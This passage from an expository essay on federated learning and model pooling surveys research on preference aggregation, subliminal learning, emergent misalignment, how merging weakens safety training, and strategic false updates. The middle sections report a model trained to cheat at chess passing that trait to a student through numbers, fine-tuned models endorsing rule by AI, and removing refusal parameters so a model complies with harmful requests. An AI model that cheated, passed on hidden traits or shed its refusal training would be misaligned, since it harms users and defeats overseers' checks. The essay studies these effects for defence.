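So far every player in a group has had to use the same model, an arrangement Donahue and Kleinberg call uniform federation. They also study two more flexible kinds. In coarse-grained federation, each player mixes the shared model with its own in a proportion it chooses. In fine-grained federation, each player sets a separate weight for every other player's model.

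If hospitals A and B have ten records each and their true averages differ by 3 minutes, A's best estimate of its own average gives the average of B's records a weight of about 34%. The squared error is then 6.6, compared with 7.25 with equal weights and 10 if A uses only its own records. With a thousand records each, the best weight for B is about 1%, and the error falls only from 0.1 to 0.099. Mixing in the best proportion never hurts, but a participant that already has a lot of data gains very little.

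Coarse-grained and fine-grained federation also make the full pool more stable. Donahue and Kleinberg consider three players with 30 cases each and one with 300. All four are above the threshold, so they would leave a uniform pool. Under coarse-grained federation, no player wants to leave the full pool alone, but the three small players would have a slightly lower error as a group of three (0.278) than in the full pool (0.280). Under fine-grained federation, the full pool is best for everyone, and the small players' error falls to 0.269. Each player can give an unhelpful contributor a weight of zero, so an extra contributor cannot make that player worse off.

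These guarantees depend on good weights, and participants must choose the weights without knowing exactly how much they differ. If A gives B a weight of 34% and their averages turn out to be 10 minutes apart, A's squared error is 17.4, compared with 10 without pooling. Fine-grained federation also loses the privacy of secure aggregation, because secure aggregation reveals only a single sum and each participant needs a different mixture.

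With neural networks, participants usually personalise by fine-tuning a copy of the shared model on their own data, but this can undo some of what they gained from the pool. Kim found that training methods that fit a participant's data more closely can make the model forget categories missing from that data. A hospital that treats few children could erase most of what its model had learned about children from other participants, and its own tests would hardly show the loss.

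Another remedy is clustering, which groups similar participants and trains one model per group. This avoids compromises between groups, but each group loses the others' data, and someone has to decide which participants belong together. That is difficult for participants with few records, who most need help. Two hospitals with identical true averages and ten records each would still have sample averages over 4 minutes apart more than a third of the time.

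### Keeping contributions separate

A pool can also keep each contribution as a separate part and select which parts to use for each input. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model this way in *FlexOlmo*. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which many layers have several interchangeable blocks (experts) and a router selects which of them process each piece of text.

All the owners of private data start from the same public model. Each owner copies the model's expert blocks and trains the copy on its own data, while the original blocks and the rest of the network stay frozen. Because every owner's expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts also work reasonably well with each other. Shi and colleagues found that if owners continued training without the frozen model, their experts became too different to combine easily.

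Each owner also trains a list of numbers that represents its kind of text. To assemble the full model, the builder adds all the experts and stacks their lists to form the router, which sends each piece of text to the experts whose lists match it best. The owners never have to train together or see each other's data. An owner can later withdraw by having its expert and list deleted, which removes its data's influence without retraining. Federated averaging has no equivalent way to withdraw, because one participant's update changes the starting point for everyone's later updates.

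Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven stand-ins for private datasets, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms, and on earlier merging methods by 10.1%. The largest gains came on tasks related to the added datasets. A combination of experts also helped on some tasks where no single dataset had.

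The design has drawbacks. Every contributor must build on the same public model, and the combined model grows with each one. The router learns to choose between the public expert and one private expert, but not between two private experts. Shi and colleagues partly compensate by having the router select a private expert only when it beats the public one by a margin. Withdrawing an expert also removes its capabilities from the combined model, and does not undo what others have already learned from the model's answers.

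FlexOlmo's contributors had different data, but they all trained their experts for the same task, predicting text. It is less obvious what a pool should do when participants want different outputs for the same input.

### Different data and opposed objectives

If hospital A's operations take longer because its patients are older, a shared model that takes each patient's age as an input can close the gap *d* and be right for both hospitals. The gap came from leaving out age, not from a real disagreement between them.

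Now suppose two users see the same question with the same two answers, one short and one detailed. User A prefers the short answer and user B the detailed one, and no further fact about the question or the answers would change their preferences. Let *p* be the probability that a shared model gives to the short answer being better. A common loss is −log *p* for A and −log(1 − *p*) for B. The sum is lowest at *p* = ½, so the best shared model rates the two answers as equally likely to be better, which is useless to both users. If three of four users prefer the short answer, the best value is ¾, and a system that picks the likelier answer will always pick the one the fourth user likes less. More data does not change the best value of *p* in either case.

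Conflicts like this matter for language models because developers often train them on human preferences. They first train a reward model to score answers by how much people would like them, then train the language model to give high-scoring answers. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes pools in which one participant's data may contain only judgements of helpfulness and another's only judgements of harmlessness. A reward model can be designed to infer a hidden summary of each user's preferences, but when it is trained on so little data, with no examples of how other users differ, the summary often carries no information.

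If the model knows whom it is serving, it can give short answers to participants who prefer them and detailed answers to those who want detail. If it must give everyone the same answer, the rule for aggregating preferences determines whose preferences count. Suppose one answer scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 with three groups, and another scores 0.5 with all three. Ranking answers by their average or highest score favours the first, while ranking them by their lowest score favours the second.

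*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares these three rules with an adaptive one that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. Each country in a set of international opinion surveys was one participant. A small language model predicted how people would answer survey questions, each country scored the predictions against its own preferences, and the server combined the scores into one training reward.

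The choice of rule for combining the countries' scores made little difference. In one set of runs, Srewa and colleagues measured the distance between the model's predicted answers and each country's preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. Ordinary supervised training gave an average distance of 0.10. Training on the combined scores reduced it to 0.05 when the rule used the lowest, average or adaptive score, and to 0.03 when it used the highest. The distance for the worst-served country was 0.06 or 0.07 under every rule.

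In a second task, the model ranked the possible answers. On one reward measure, where 1 is a perfect ranking, the adaptive rule had the best average score (0.61, against 0.58 for plain averaging), but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country (0.47 against 0.45). Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule for protecting badly served groups, but these figures give only mixed support for that. The rule reverts to plain averaging when the groups' scores are nearly equal, which helps explain why the two often gave the same results. It also gives groups a reason to misreport, because a group gains influence by appearing dissatisfied.

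Predicting survey answers is a mild test of conflict between objectives. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement, a prediction of 50% is fairly close for both. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their data may make agreement between groups relatively easy, and they call for tests with more directly opposed preferences.

### Sharing what opponents have in common

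*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 40 simulated users in four groups. Some preferred elementary explanations and others PhD-level ones, and some preferred humour and others no humour. Users in opposed groups gave opposite labels to the same kinds of answer pair. The researchers trained shared reward models in several ways, then trained a copy for each user on that user's preferences for ten steps.

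| How the starting model was trained | Accuracy before local training | Accuracy after ten local steps |
|---|---|---|
| On everyone's data in one place | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| Separately for each true group | 92.20% | 91.45% |
| By federated averaging, with equal groups | 50.40% | 93.45% |
| By federated averaging, with groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 | 61.80% | 61.75% |
| The same unequal groups, but sampled equally | 54.95% | 92.35% |

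The federated model in the third row starts at chance accuracy, as the calculation predicts. But after ten local steps it beats the models trained separately for each group, even though those were given the true groups. Kim and colleagues explain this by dividing the task in two. Every user's model has to recognise whether an answer is funny, but users differ over whether funny is good. Averaging reinforced the ability to recognise humour, while the opposite preferences largely cancelled out. This left the averaged model with only weak preferences, so a few steps could shift it in either direction. The model trained on everyone's data in one place was no more accurate at the start, but its scores were much more extreme, so ten steps hardly changed it.

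Differing preferences cancel out only when the groups are balanced. With unequal groups, the shared model adopted the majority's preferences. Before local training, its accuracy was 98% for one of the larger groups and close to 10% for one of the smaller ones. Choosing participants evenly from the four groups in each round largely fixed this. In practice nobody knows the groups, so Kim and colleagues developed FedGD, which finds them by training several models and checking which fits each user best. The clusters did not have to match the groups exactly. Accuracy after ten steps was between 91.0% and 92.8% with two, three or four clusters.

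Longer training also reduced the problem. With 400 rounds instead of 200, ordinary federated averaging on the unequal groups reached 90.6% after ten local steps, against 92.4% for FedGD, and the two were level after 80 local steps. So in this experiment, balancing helped mainly by speeding up training.

The gains were smaller with real people. In a test on the judgements of 34 annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, FedGD reached 64.4% accuracy after 240 local steps, compared with 63.0% for ordinary federated averaging and 54.6% for annotators training alone. A clustering method that trained a separate model for each group of annotators reached only 57.1%. These figures come from a single run, and accuracy varied widely between annotators, so FedGD's lead over federated averaging may be noise. The advantage of sharing over training alone is more convincing, and it also held for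 two larger models, though it was smaller.

The simulated users' disagreement was unusually simple because they all cared about the same two qualities and differed only in which side they preferred. If one user judged answers by humour and another by factual accuracy, averaging would have less to reinforce.

### Sending each question to the right judge

A pool can keep every participant's reward model and choose one for each question, instead of averaging them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* for a model that answers questions about images. Each participant trains its own reward model and keeps it private. The participants jointly train a router to recognise whose data a question and answer most resemble. While the shared model trains, the server sends each of the model's answers to the participant that the router selects, and that participant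 returns a single score.

In the main experiment, one participant specialised in questions about diagrams, one in the positions of objects, and one in text on books, maps and posters. The image model's mean accuracy on these questions was 76.40% before any training on the participants' preferences. Routing raised it to 79.99%. Averaging the reward models' parameters lowered it to 69.70%, and averaging their scores lowered it to 62.70%, so a participant would have been better off with the original model than with either kind of averaging. On eight kinds of question in which no participant specialised, mean accuracy was about 6 points higher with routing than with averaged parameters.

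Much of the gain depended on two steps. First, because reward models use different scales, each participant rescales its scores by its own average and spread before sending them. Without this step, accuracy fell to 62.06%. Second, the router had to keep learning as the shared model's answers changed. Freezing it reduced accuracy to 68.35%. In another test, with training questions unlike any participant's data, Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule did slightly better than routing. The rule uses every participant's score, which may be safer when no participant is an expert.

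These participants mostly had different specialities, and each question had one correct answer. The router learns only from questions and answers, so it can tell a diagram from a street map. But if two participants judged the same pair of answers in opposite ways, the router would have no basis for choosing between them. It would still pick one, and everyone who used the shared model would get that participant's preference.

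## Can a capability be shared without the goals and habits of the system that learned it?

In the pools described so far, participants gave their preferences only when asked, as labels or scores. Sharing a skill may also pass on preferences nobody asked for. Suppose hospital A has a model that reads scans well, and has also trained it to recommend early discharge because the hospital is short of beds. Hospital B wants the scan reading but has plenty of beds. Before its own model learns from A's, B needs to know whether that model will also start recommending early discharge.

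Many kinds of software separate skills from goals. A route planner stores a map and takes the destination from the driver, so a firm can share the map without imposing its own destinations. There are some signs that skills and goals might be separable in neural networks too. For example, a language model produced less toxic text after Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task vector from its parameters. But training stores skills and habits in the same parameters, and it leaves no record of which parameters do what.

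### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect that they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which goes as follows:

1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that it reads before each request) telling it that it loves cats.
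2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a student on 25,800 number sequences, and it named the cat 87% of the time. They used the smallest possible adapter and picked the step size that brought out the trait most strongly, so 87% is closer to a ceiling than to a typical result. When they trained all the parameters on the same data, the student named the cat 3% of the time.

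Feng and colleagues found that training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly if the student saw 500,000 sequences. This contradicts Nief and colleagues, who had seen the same contrast and concluded that the effect was an artifact of adapters. The effect can also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' students learned from a teacher that preferred wolves, under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under the default prompt of the model it was built from. A hospital that tested such a student only under the default prompt would see almost no sign of the preference.

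The filter in step 3 removes everything a reader could object to, so the signal must lie in the choice of numbers. Much of it is at divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would continue the sequence differently. Ignoring those positions in training mostly removes the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). But finding them requires versions of the teacher with other traits, which a receiver is unlikely to have. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate which training examples caused a behaviour. Removing as little as 10% of the examples sometimes undid much of the effect.

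A fondness for cats does no harm to a pool, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that matter more, again with a teacher and student that came from the same model.

| Teacher's trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Same model before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% |
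| Trying to cheat in a chess game it could not win fairly | 100,000 number sequences | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% |

Students of teachers that did not cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers was not itself the cause. The chess result is the more worrying one for a pool, because cheating is close to what people mean by a bad goal. It came from training on the teacher's probabilities for each next token (piece of text), which contain more information than the text alone, whereas the letter-counting student saw only text.

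### Why the common starting model matters

A two-parameter version of the hospital model shows how a trait can be passed on through unrelated data. Suppose the model predicts the length of an operation, in hours, as (*u* + *v*) times the tumour's width in centimetres, and recommends a hospital stay, in days, of *u* times the width. It starts with *u* = 2 and *v* = 1, so for a 2 cm tumour it predicts a 6-hour operation and recommends a 4-day stay.

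Hospital A wants shorter stays and retrains its copy until *u* is 1. This cuts the recommended stay to 2 days and, as a side effect, the predicted operation time to 4 hours. Hospital B starts from the original model and trains only on A's predicted operation times. To match them, it must lower *u* + *v* from 3 to 2, and because the two parameters have the same slope, each falls by 0.5. B's *u* is now 1.5, so its model recommends a 3-day stay, which is half of A's reduction, even though B never saw A's recommended stays. If B's model had computed stays from a third parameter, the same training would have left them at 4 days.

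Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. For one small training step and a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Let Δ_T be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and *g* the list of slopes of the model's output on some input, one per parameter, at the common start. The student's error on that input is then roughly *g* · Δ_T (multiply matching entries and add). With a step size η, and leaving out a constant, the student's step is

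$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,(g \cdot \Delta_T)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\,(g \cdot \Delta_T)^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so for any input the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves towards it. The proof holds only if the student starts at or very near the teacher's starting parameters. If it starts elsewhere, its slopes differ and the product can have either sign. The proof also covers only a single step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, while real students take hundreds or thousands. It also doesn't give the size of the student's change.

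*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition with small language models that differed in one respect at a time. It compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
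| Same initial parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a common starting point is not necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. One run in the fourth row rose by 61.1 points, though the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general command of language. The contrast was smaller in a second family of models, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 for the others.

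*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mechanical explanation of why the common model matters. It found that the cat prompt works largely by adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal signals. The student learns a similar vector because that helps it predict the teacher's numbers. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors. A vector for a trait in an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

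This account also predicts some failures. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, no steering vector could shift the model's preference, and subliminal learning failed too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a prompted teacher could not pass on the more complex bias that AI is superior to humans, and that even simple preferences transferred meaningfully in only one of four models. But a single vector does not seem to explain everything the student learns. The best vector Dubiński and colleagues could build for letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy, while the student reached 59.8%.

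Averaging, task arithmetic and FlexOlmo's experts work because all participants start from the same model, but this shared starting point also makes them most receptive to traits hidden in each other's outputs. If they exchange parameters, they pass traits on directly, because the traits are in the parameters they send.

### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

A contributor's model may also have a bad habit that the contributor doesn't know about. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) lists endorsements of rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny among these answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it in several families of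 models by fine-tuning them on bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice. A firm that trained an adapter on its own old, insecure code might unintentionally cause emergent misalignment, and would then be sharing it with its partners along with the programming skill.

Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising), trained models on harmful examples from one combination, and tested them on all twelve. Harmful behaviour spread more easily between subjects when the task stayed the same than it did between tasks. So when a pool receives a model trained to give medical advice, its operators should probably test the model on financial advice before testing it on summarising medical papers. The models also gave more harmful answers to open-ended questions than to questions that left little room for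 such answers.

It is less clear why a narrow lesson spreads. One explanation, which Askin and colleagues cite, is that training can push a model towards harmful behaviour in general more easily than it can teach harm in one subject alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to try to prevent this spread, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better outside it.

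Other researchers have kept the harm narrow by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. A pool could adopt the same penalty, but it may backfire. When Feng and colleagues added penalties that hold a student close to its starting point, subliminal learning became stronger. They suggest that a hidden preference is a simple change, and that such penalties favour simple changes over memorising the teacher's numbers one by one. Unless a pool's operators know which of the two problems they have, they cannot tell whether the penalty will help.

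### What merging does to safety training

Developers train most public language models to refuse harmful requests. Because this training changes a model's parameters, averaging them with those of models without this training can weaken its effect.

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that naively merging specialised models into a safety-trained one made it less safe. Later results are more mixed. In *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues merged either a maths skill or a public "uncensored" model that no longer refuses requests into each of three original models. They used four merging methods at five strengths, producing 120 merged models, and counted how many of 400 harmful requests each one complied with.

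The original Qwen and Llama models complied with 20% and 17% of harmful requests. Adding the maths skill did not raise these figures at any strength, while adding the uncensored model raised them to as much as 61% and 54%. The apparent safety gain from maths in these two models came mostly from an error in scoring requests for copyrighted text. Mistral began at 48% and rose to between 51% and 65% with either addition. The choice of merging method made little difference. An honest contribution of maths therefore made the model with weak safety training less safe, but not the two with firm safety training, so a pool would have to test its own starting model to know whether such a contribution would be harmful.

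Plain requests are also a weak test of safety. Both groups of models had looked safe on them, but under a set of publicly known attacks, the Qwen models with maths merged in complied with 66% to 76% of harmful requests, and the Llama models complied with 22% to 24%. Ma and colleagues found that the original Qwen model was also vulnerable to attack, so merging seems to have passed on the weakness rather than created it.

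Merging models preserves their knowledge better than their tendency to avoid toxic text. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging two instruction-following models with the base models they came from. As the base model's share increased, the merged models' scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the base models' level, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

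### Separation through outputs

If B wants to learn from A's answers without picking up A's habits, the best-supported precaution is to use a student unrelated to A's model. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's text to a Nemotron model instead of a Qwen one, the Nemotron model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn to count letters, since direct training took it to 80.9%, but it did not learn the skill from unrelated text. The researchers tested only one trait and one pair of models, and did not check whether a skill B wanted would transfer at the same time.

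Text that carries meaning is harder to clean. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as fondness for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and an AI judge told what to look for removes any answer in which it detects the preference. Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that the preference still reached students from other model families. Later work, which Feng and colleagues review, attributes this to faint clues in the wording that people and AI judges can often spot. Using a student unrelated to the teacher protects B from signals that affect only sibling models, but not from a bias present in the text itself.

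The precaution is much weaker if A shares probabilities as well as text. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in the smaller models a common starting point gave no consistent advantage. The preference passes partly because the student receives the teacher's probabilities for words like "bear" even when nobody writes the word. In one test with a student larger than its teacher, removing animal names from the training signal eliminated almost all of the effect.

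Having B write all the training text itself does not help much. In an experiment by Askin and colleagues, the student wrote every answer and a harmful teacher only scored the student's tokens. The student still became harmful, more so than when it trained on text the teacher wrote. The subject of the training text affected how much harmful behavior transferred, but the teacher determined where that behavior appeared. Checking the teacher is therefore at least as important as checking the data.

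### Separation in adapters

An adapter changes few parameters, but it can still pick up the teacher's habits along with the skill. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, smaller adapters picked up the teacher's preference more strongly. Dubiński and colleagues found that confining adapters to the layers that relate words to one another raised the letter-counting student from 44.1% to 59.8%. Limiting which parameters a contributor may change therefore does not keep a habit out unless somebody knows where the habit is stored.

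One advantage of adapters is that B can inspect them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes how to identify an acquired trait by comparing the adapter's parameters with directions that represent words in the original model. This method doesn't need the training data, but it presumably works best for traits that a word can name. B should also check for more than one trait at a time. In tests of 30 colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could also raise a student's preference for others, in rough clusters. No study covered here shows an adapter that reliably transfers a skill without also transferring its maker's habits.

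### Separation in whole models

Sharing a whole model also shares its goals and habits, but researchers have separated at least one habit from capability. Ma and colleagues removed the part of Qwen's parameters most closely tied to refusing requests. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 20% to 64%, while scores fell only from 80% to 79% on school maths and from 74% to 73% on general knowledge. This shows how easily a pool could lose a safeguard with little drop in its test results.

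The same fact suggests a defence. Ma and colleagues measure how much a task vector overlaps with the parameters tied to refusal, then remove the overlap before merging. The measure distinguished models made to stop refusing from models trained on ordinary skills, but the models it caught were made with the same method the researchers had used to locate refusal. Removing the overlap does not repair a starting model that is already weak, or damage to safety that lies in other parameters. SafeMERGE, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes, takes a coarser approach and merges only selected layers to preserve safety training.

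Another option is to restore safety with data. Hammoud and colleagues included synthetic safety examples when choosing how to combine the models, a step that has to be repeated for each new merge. The most encouraging result comes from Askin and colleagues, who retrained their harmful models on good examples from one subject and task. Harmful answers fell to nearly zero in most cases, even when the good examples were unrelated to the training that caused the problem. They did not test the retrained models against attacks, which is where Qwen's apparent safety failed. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that passed toxicity classifiers but drifted away from the safety-trained model on other measures. These methods work on refusal and open harm because researchers have tests for both. B would first have to suspect a habit like early discharge and then write its own test for it.

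## Why would a self-interested participant send a false update?

In the cases above, participants passed on habits unintentionally. A participant can also send a false update on purpose, even if it doesn't want to wreck the pool. It may want a shared model that suits it better, want its rivals to have a worse one, or want to avoid collecting data.

### Pulling the result towards oneself

Suppose three hospitals each report the value they want for one parameter, and the server takes the mean. Two report 0 and 4, and the third wants 10. If the third reports 10, the mean is 4.67, but if it reports 26, the mean is exactly 10. The hospital that wants 0 can then report −30, which brings the mean to 0, and the third can respond with 56. The reports never settle, because each hospital can always change its report to bring the mean back to the value it wants. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric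 Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) calls a rule that one participant can steer like this "arbitrarily manipulable".

The median of 0, 4 and 10 is 4, and it is still 4 if the third hospital reports 26. The hospital could move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would take the result further from 10. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever bring the result closer to what it wants by misreporting. Moulin proved in 1980 that the median of single numbers has this property, even against groups that coordinate their reports. (The median also limits the harm from arbitrary updates, which is a separate reason to use it.)

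With an even number of participants, there are two middle values, and averaging them can reward a false report. If two hospitals want 0 and 1 and the server takes the midpoint, the hospital that wants 0 can report −1 and get exactly 0. Moulin's remedy in effect adds a fictitious participant with a fixed report, so that there is a single middle value.

In training, participants send gradients over many rounds instead of a single wish, but exaggeration still works against averaging. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, analysed participants who estimate a common mean by exchanging parameters with their neighbours. If one of *N* participants multiplies all its gradients by *a*, its distance from the final result shrinks in the long run by the factor

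$$\frac{N}{a+N-1}$$

If the third hospital triples its gradients, the factor is 3/5, and the result moves from 4.67 to 6.8. That hospital's squared error falls by 64%, while the average squared error of all three hospitals rises by about 4.6. If all three triple their gradients, the exaggerations cancel and the result returns to 4.67, so nobody gains. But any hospital that stops exaggerating while the others continue does worse than if it had kept exaggerating.

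### More than one parameter

The simplest way to extend the median to many parameters is to take the median of each one separately. This coordinate-wise median is strategyproof against a single participant who wants the result to be as close as possible to its own preference, but not against a group. It can also give a senseless result. If three hospitals vote on how to divide a budget between three projects, and each wants to spend everything on a different one, the median for every project is zero, so the hospitals spend nothing.

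The geometric median avoids this by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. In the budget example, each project gets a third. It is as if every participant pulled the result towards its report with the same force, however far away the report is. A colluding minority cannot move the result wherever it likes, but a participant can still gain by misreporting.

A participant can sometimes bring the combined result closer to what it wants by sending a false update. Suppose a model has two parameters, plotted as a point on a map, and three hospitals' reports are combined by taking their geometric median. One hospital reports (0, 0), another reports a point extremely far to the east, and the third wants (0, 3.46). The median here is the point from which the directions to the three reports are 120 degrees apart. If everyone is honest, it is at (1, 1.73), two units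 from what the third hospital wants. If the third hospital reports (1, 3.46) instead, the median moves to (1.5, 2.6). Although the hospital didn't want the result to move east, the new median is only 1.73 units from the point it wants.

In this example, the distance when the participant reports honestly is 1.15 times the distance when it lies. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if this ratio can never exceed 1 + α. They proved that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α, since some arrangement of reports always lets a participant gain by a factor of more than 1 + α.

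The extreme cases require the liar's wish to be in a very particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues also looked at large crowds whose reports come independently from one smooth distribution. There the possible gain does have a limit, which depends on how unevenly opinions spread in different directions. More precisely, let Λ be the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the average distance at the median. The limit α is then the skewness of that curvature, which lies between

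$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}-1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Lambda-1$$

If the curvature is the same in every direction, Λ is 1 and participants gain nothing by lying. If Λ is 4, α is between 0.25 and 3. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that participants gain by moving their reports towards the most polarised direction, which makes the reports more uneven and further increases the incentive to lie. Stretching the space before taking the median can reduce the incentive, but nobody has a general method for finding the right stretch.

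### Spoiling the model for rivals

A company that competes with the other members of its pool may care less about where the shared model ends up than about having a better model than they do. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, described this as a game. Each of *N* players has its own data and wants to estimate an unknown average, μ. The players send their sample averages to a server, which returns the mean of what it receives. Player *i* ends up with an estimate θᵢ and the reward

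$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \|\theta_j - \mu\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_i\,\|\theta_i - \mu\|^2$$

The first term is the rivals' average squared error, which the player wants to be large. The second is the player's own squared error, and λ sets how much the player cares about its own accuracy compared with harming the others.

Suppose player *i* adds noise αξ to its message, where ξ is random, averages zero and has an expected squared size of 1. The server's mean then shifts by αξ/*N*. Player *i* knows ξ, so it can subtract the shift and recover the clean mean. A rival cannot. If the rival's error would have been *e*, its expected squared error is now

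$$\mathbb{E}\left\|e + \frac{\alpha\xi}{N}\right\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}$$

The cross term disappears because the noise is independent of everything else. The noise therefore raises player *i*'s reward by α²/*N*² and has no downside for the player, however much it values its own accuracy, so more noise is always better for it.

With four hospitals, ten records each and a variance of 100, as in the earlier examples, the expected squared error is 10 for a hospital working alone and 2.5 in an honest pool. If one hospital adds noise with α = 20 minutes, its own error stays at 2.5, while the other three have an error of 27.5 if they trust the server. They can reduce this error by mixing the server's answer with their own average. If they know how much noise to expect, their best choice is to give their own data 77% of the weight, which brings the error down to 8.3, barely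 better than working alone. As long as they give the server's answer any weight, the dishonest hospital gains by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues proved that the game therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone's manipulation stays finite.

Real saboteurs might limit their distortion, because an extreme report would stand out. If players can distort their reports only by adding noise up to some limit, they all add the maximum, but the pool can still be useful. When the limit equals the typical sampling error of one hospital, each of the four hospitals has a squared error of 4. Moderate noise is also hard to prove, because it has much the same effect as leaving out a random part of one's records.

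### Making noise expensive

Dorner and colleagues' remedy is to charge each player for being different from the others. It adapts peer prediction, a method for getting honest ratings when nobody knows the right answer, which pays raters according to how well their ratings predict other people's. Here, player *i* sends a message *mᵢ* and pays a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the mean of all messages:

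$$p_i = C\,\|m_i - \bar m\|^2$$

Each penalty is then shared equally among the other players. Noise of size α raises the sender's own penalty by *C*(*N* − 1)²α²/*N*² on average. It also moves the mean away from everyone else, which raises their penalties, and the sender gets back *C*α²/*N*² from those. Sabotage therefore loses money if

$$C\,\frac{(N-1)^2 - 1}{N^2}\,\alpha^2 > \frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}$$

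For four hospitals, *C* must exceed 1/8 to deter sabotage. If *C* is 0.2, a saboteur who adds noise of 20 minutes gains 25 but receives a net penalty of 40. For two hospitals, no value of *C* deters sabotage, because both are always equally far from their mean.

Under this penalty, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Expected payments are zero when everyone is honest. In a pool of four, joining beats working alone if λ is above 4/9 and the others are honest. The game also has dishonest equilibria. Dorner and colleagues consider these hard to coordinate on, but they also cite a 2014 experiment in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though honesty was an equilibrium.

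The proven result for training over many rounds is weaker. A large enough penalty in each round keeps the noise below any level the pool chooses, provided the loss has a single lowest point and participants only add random noise. The experiments used neural networks, which do not meet the first condition. One network classified handwritten characters from 3,597 writers (the FeMNIST dataset), and another classified tweets by sentiment. Three random participants contributed to each of 10,650 steps, and a third of all participants could add noise.

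| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when everyone is honest | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in the model's loss from noise | 0.042 (at noise level 9) | 0.079 (at noise level 5) |
| Largest *C* tested | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Net penalty that 90% of honest participants stay below, at that *C* | 0.006 | 0.034 |

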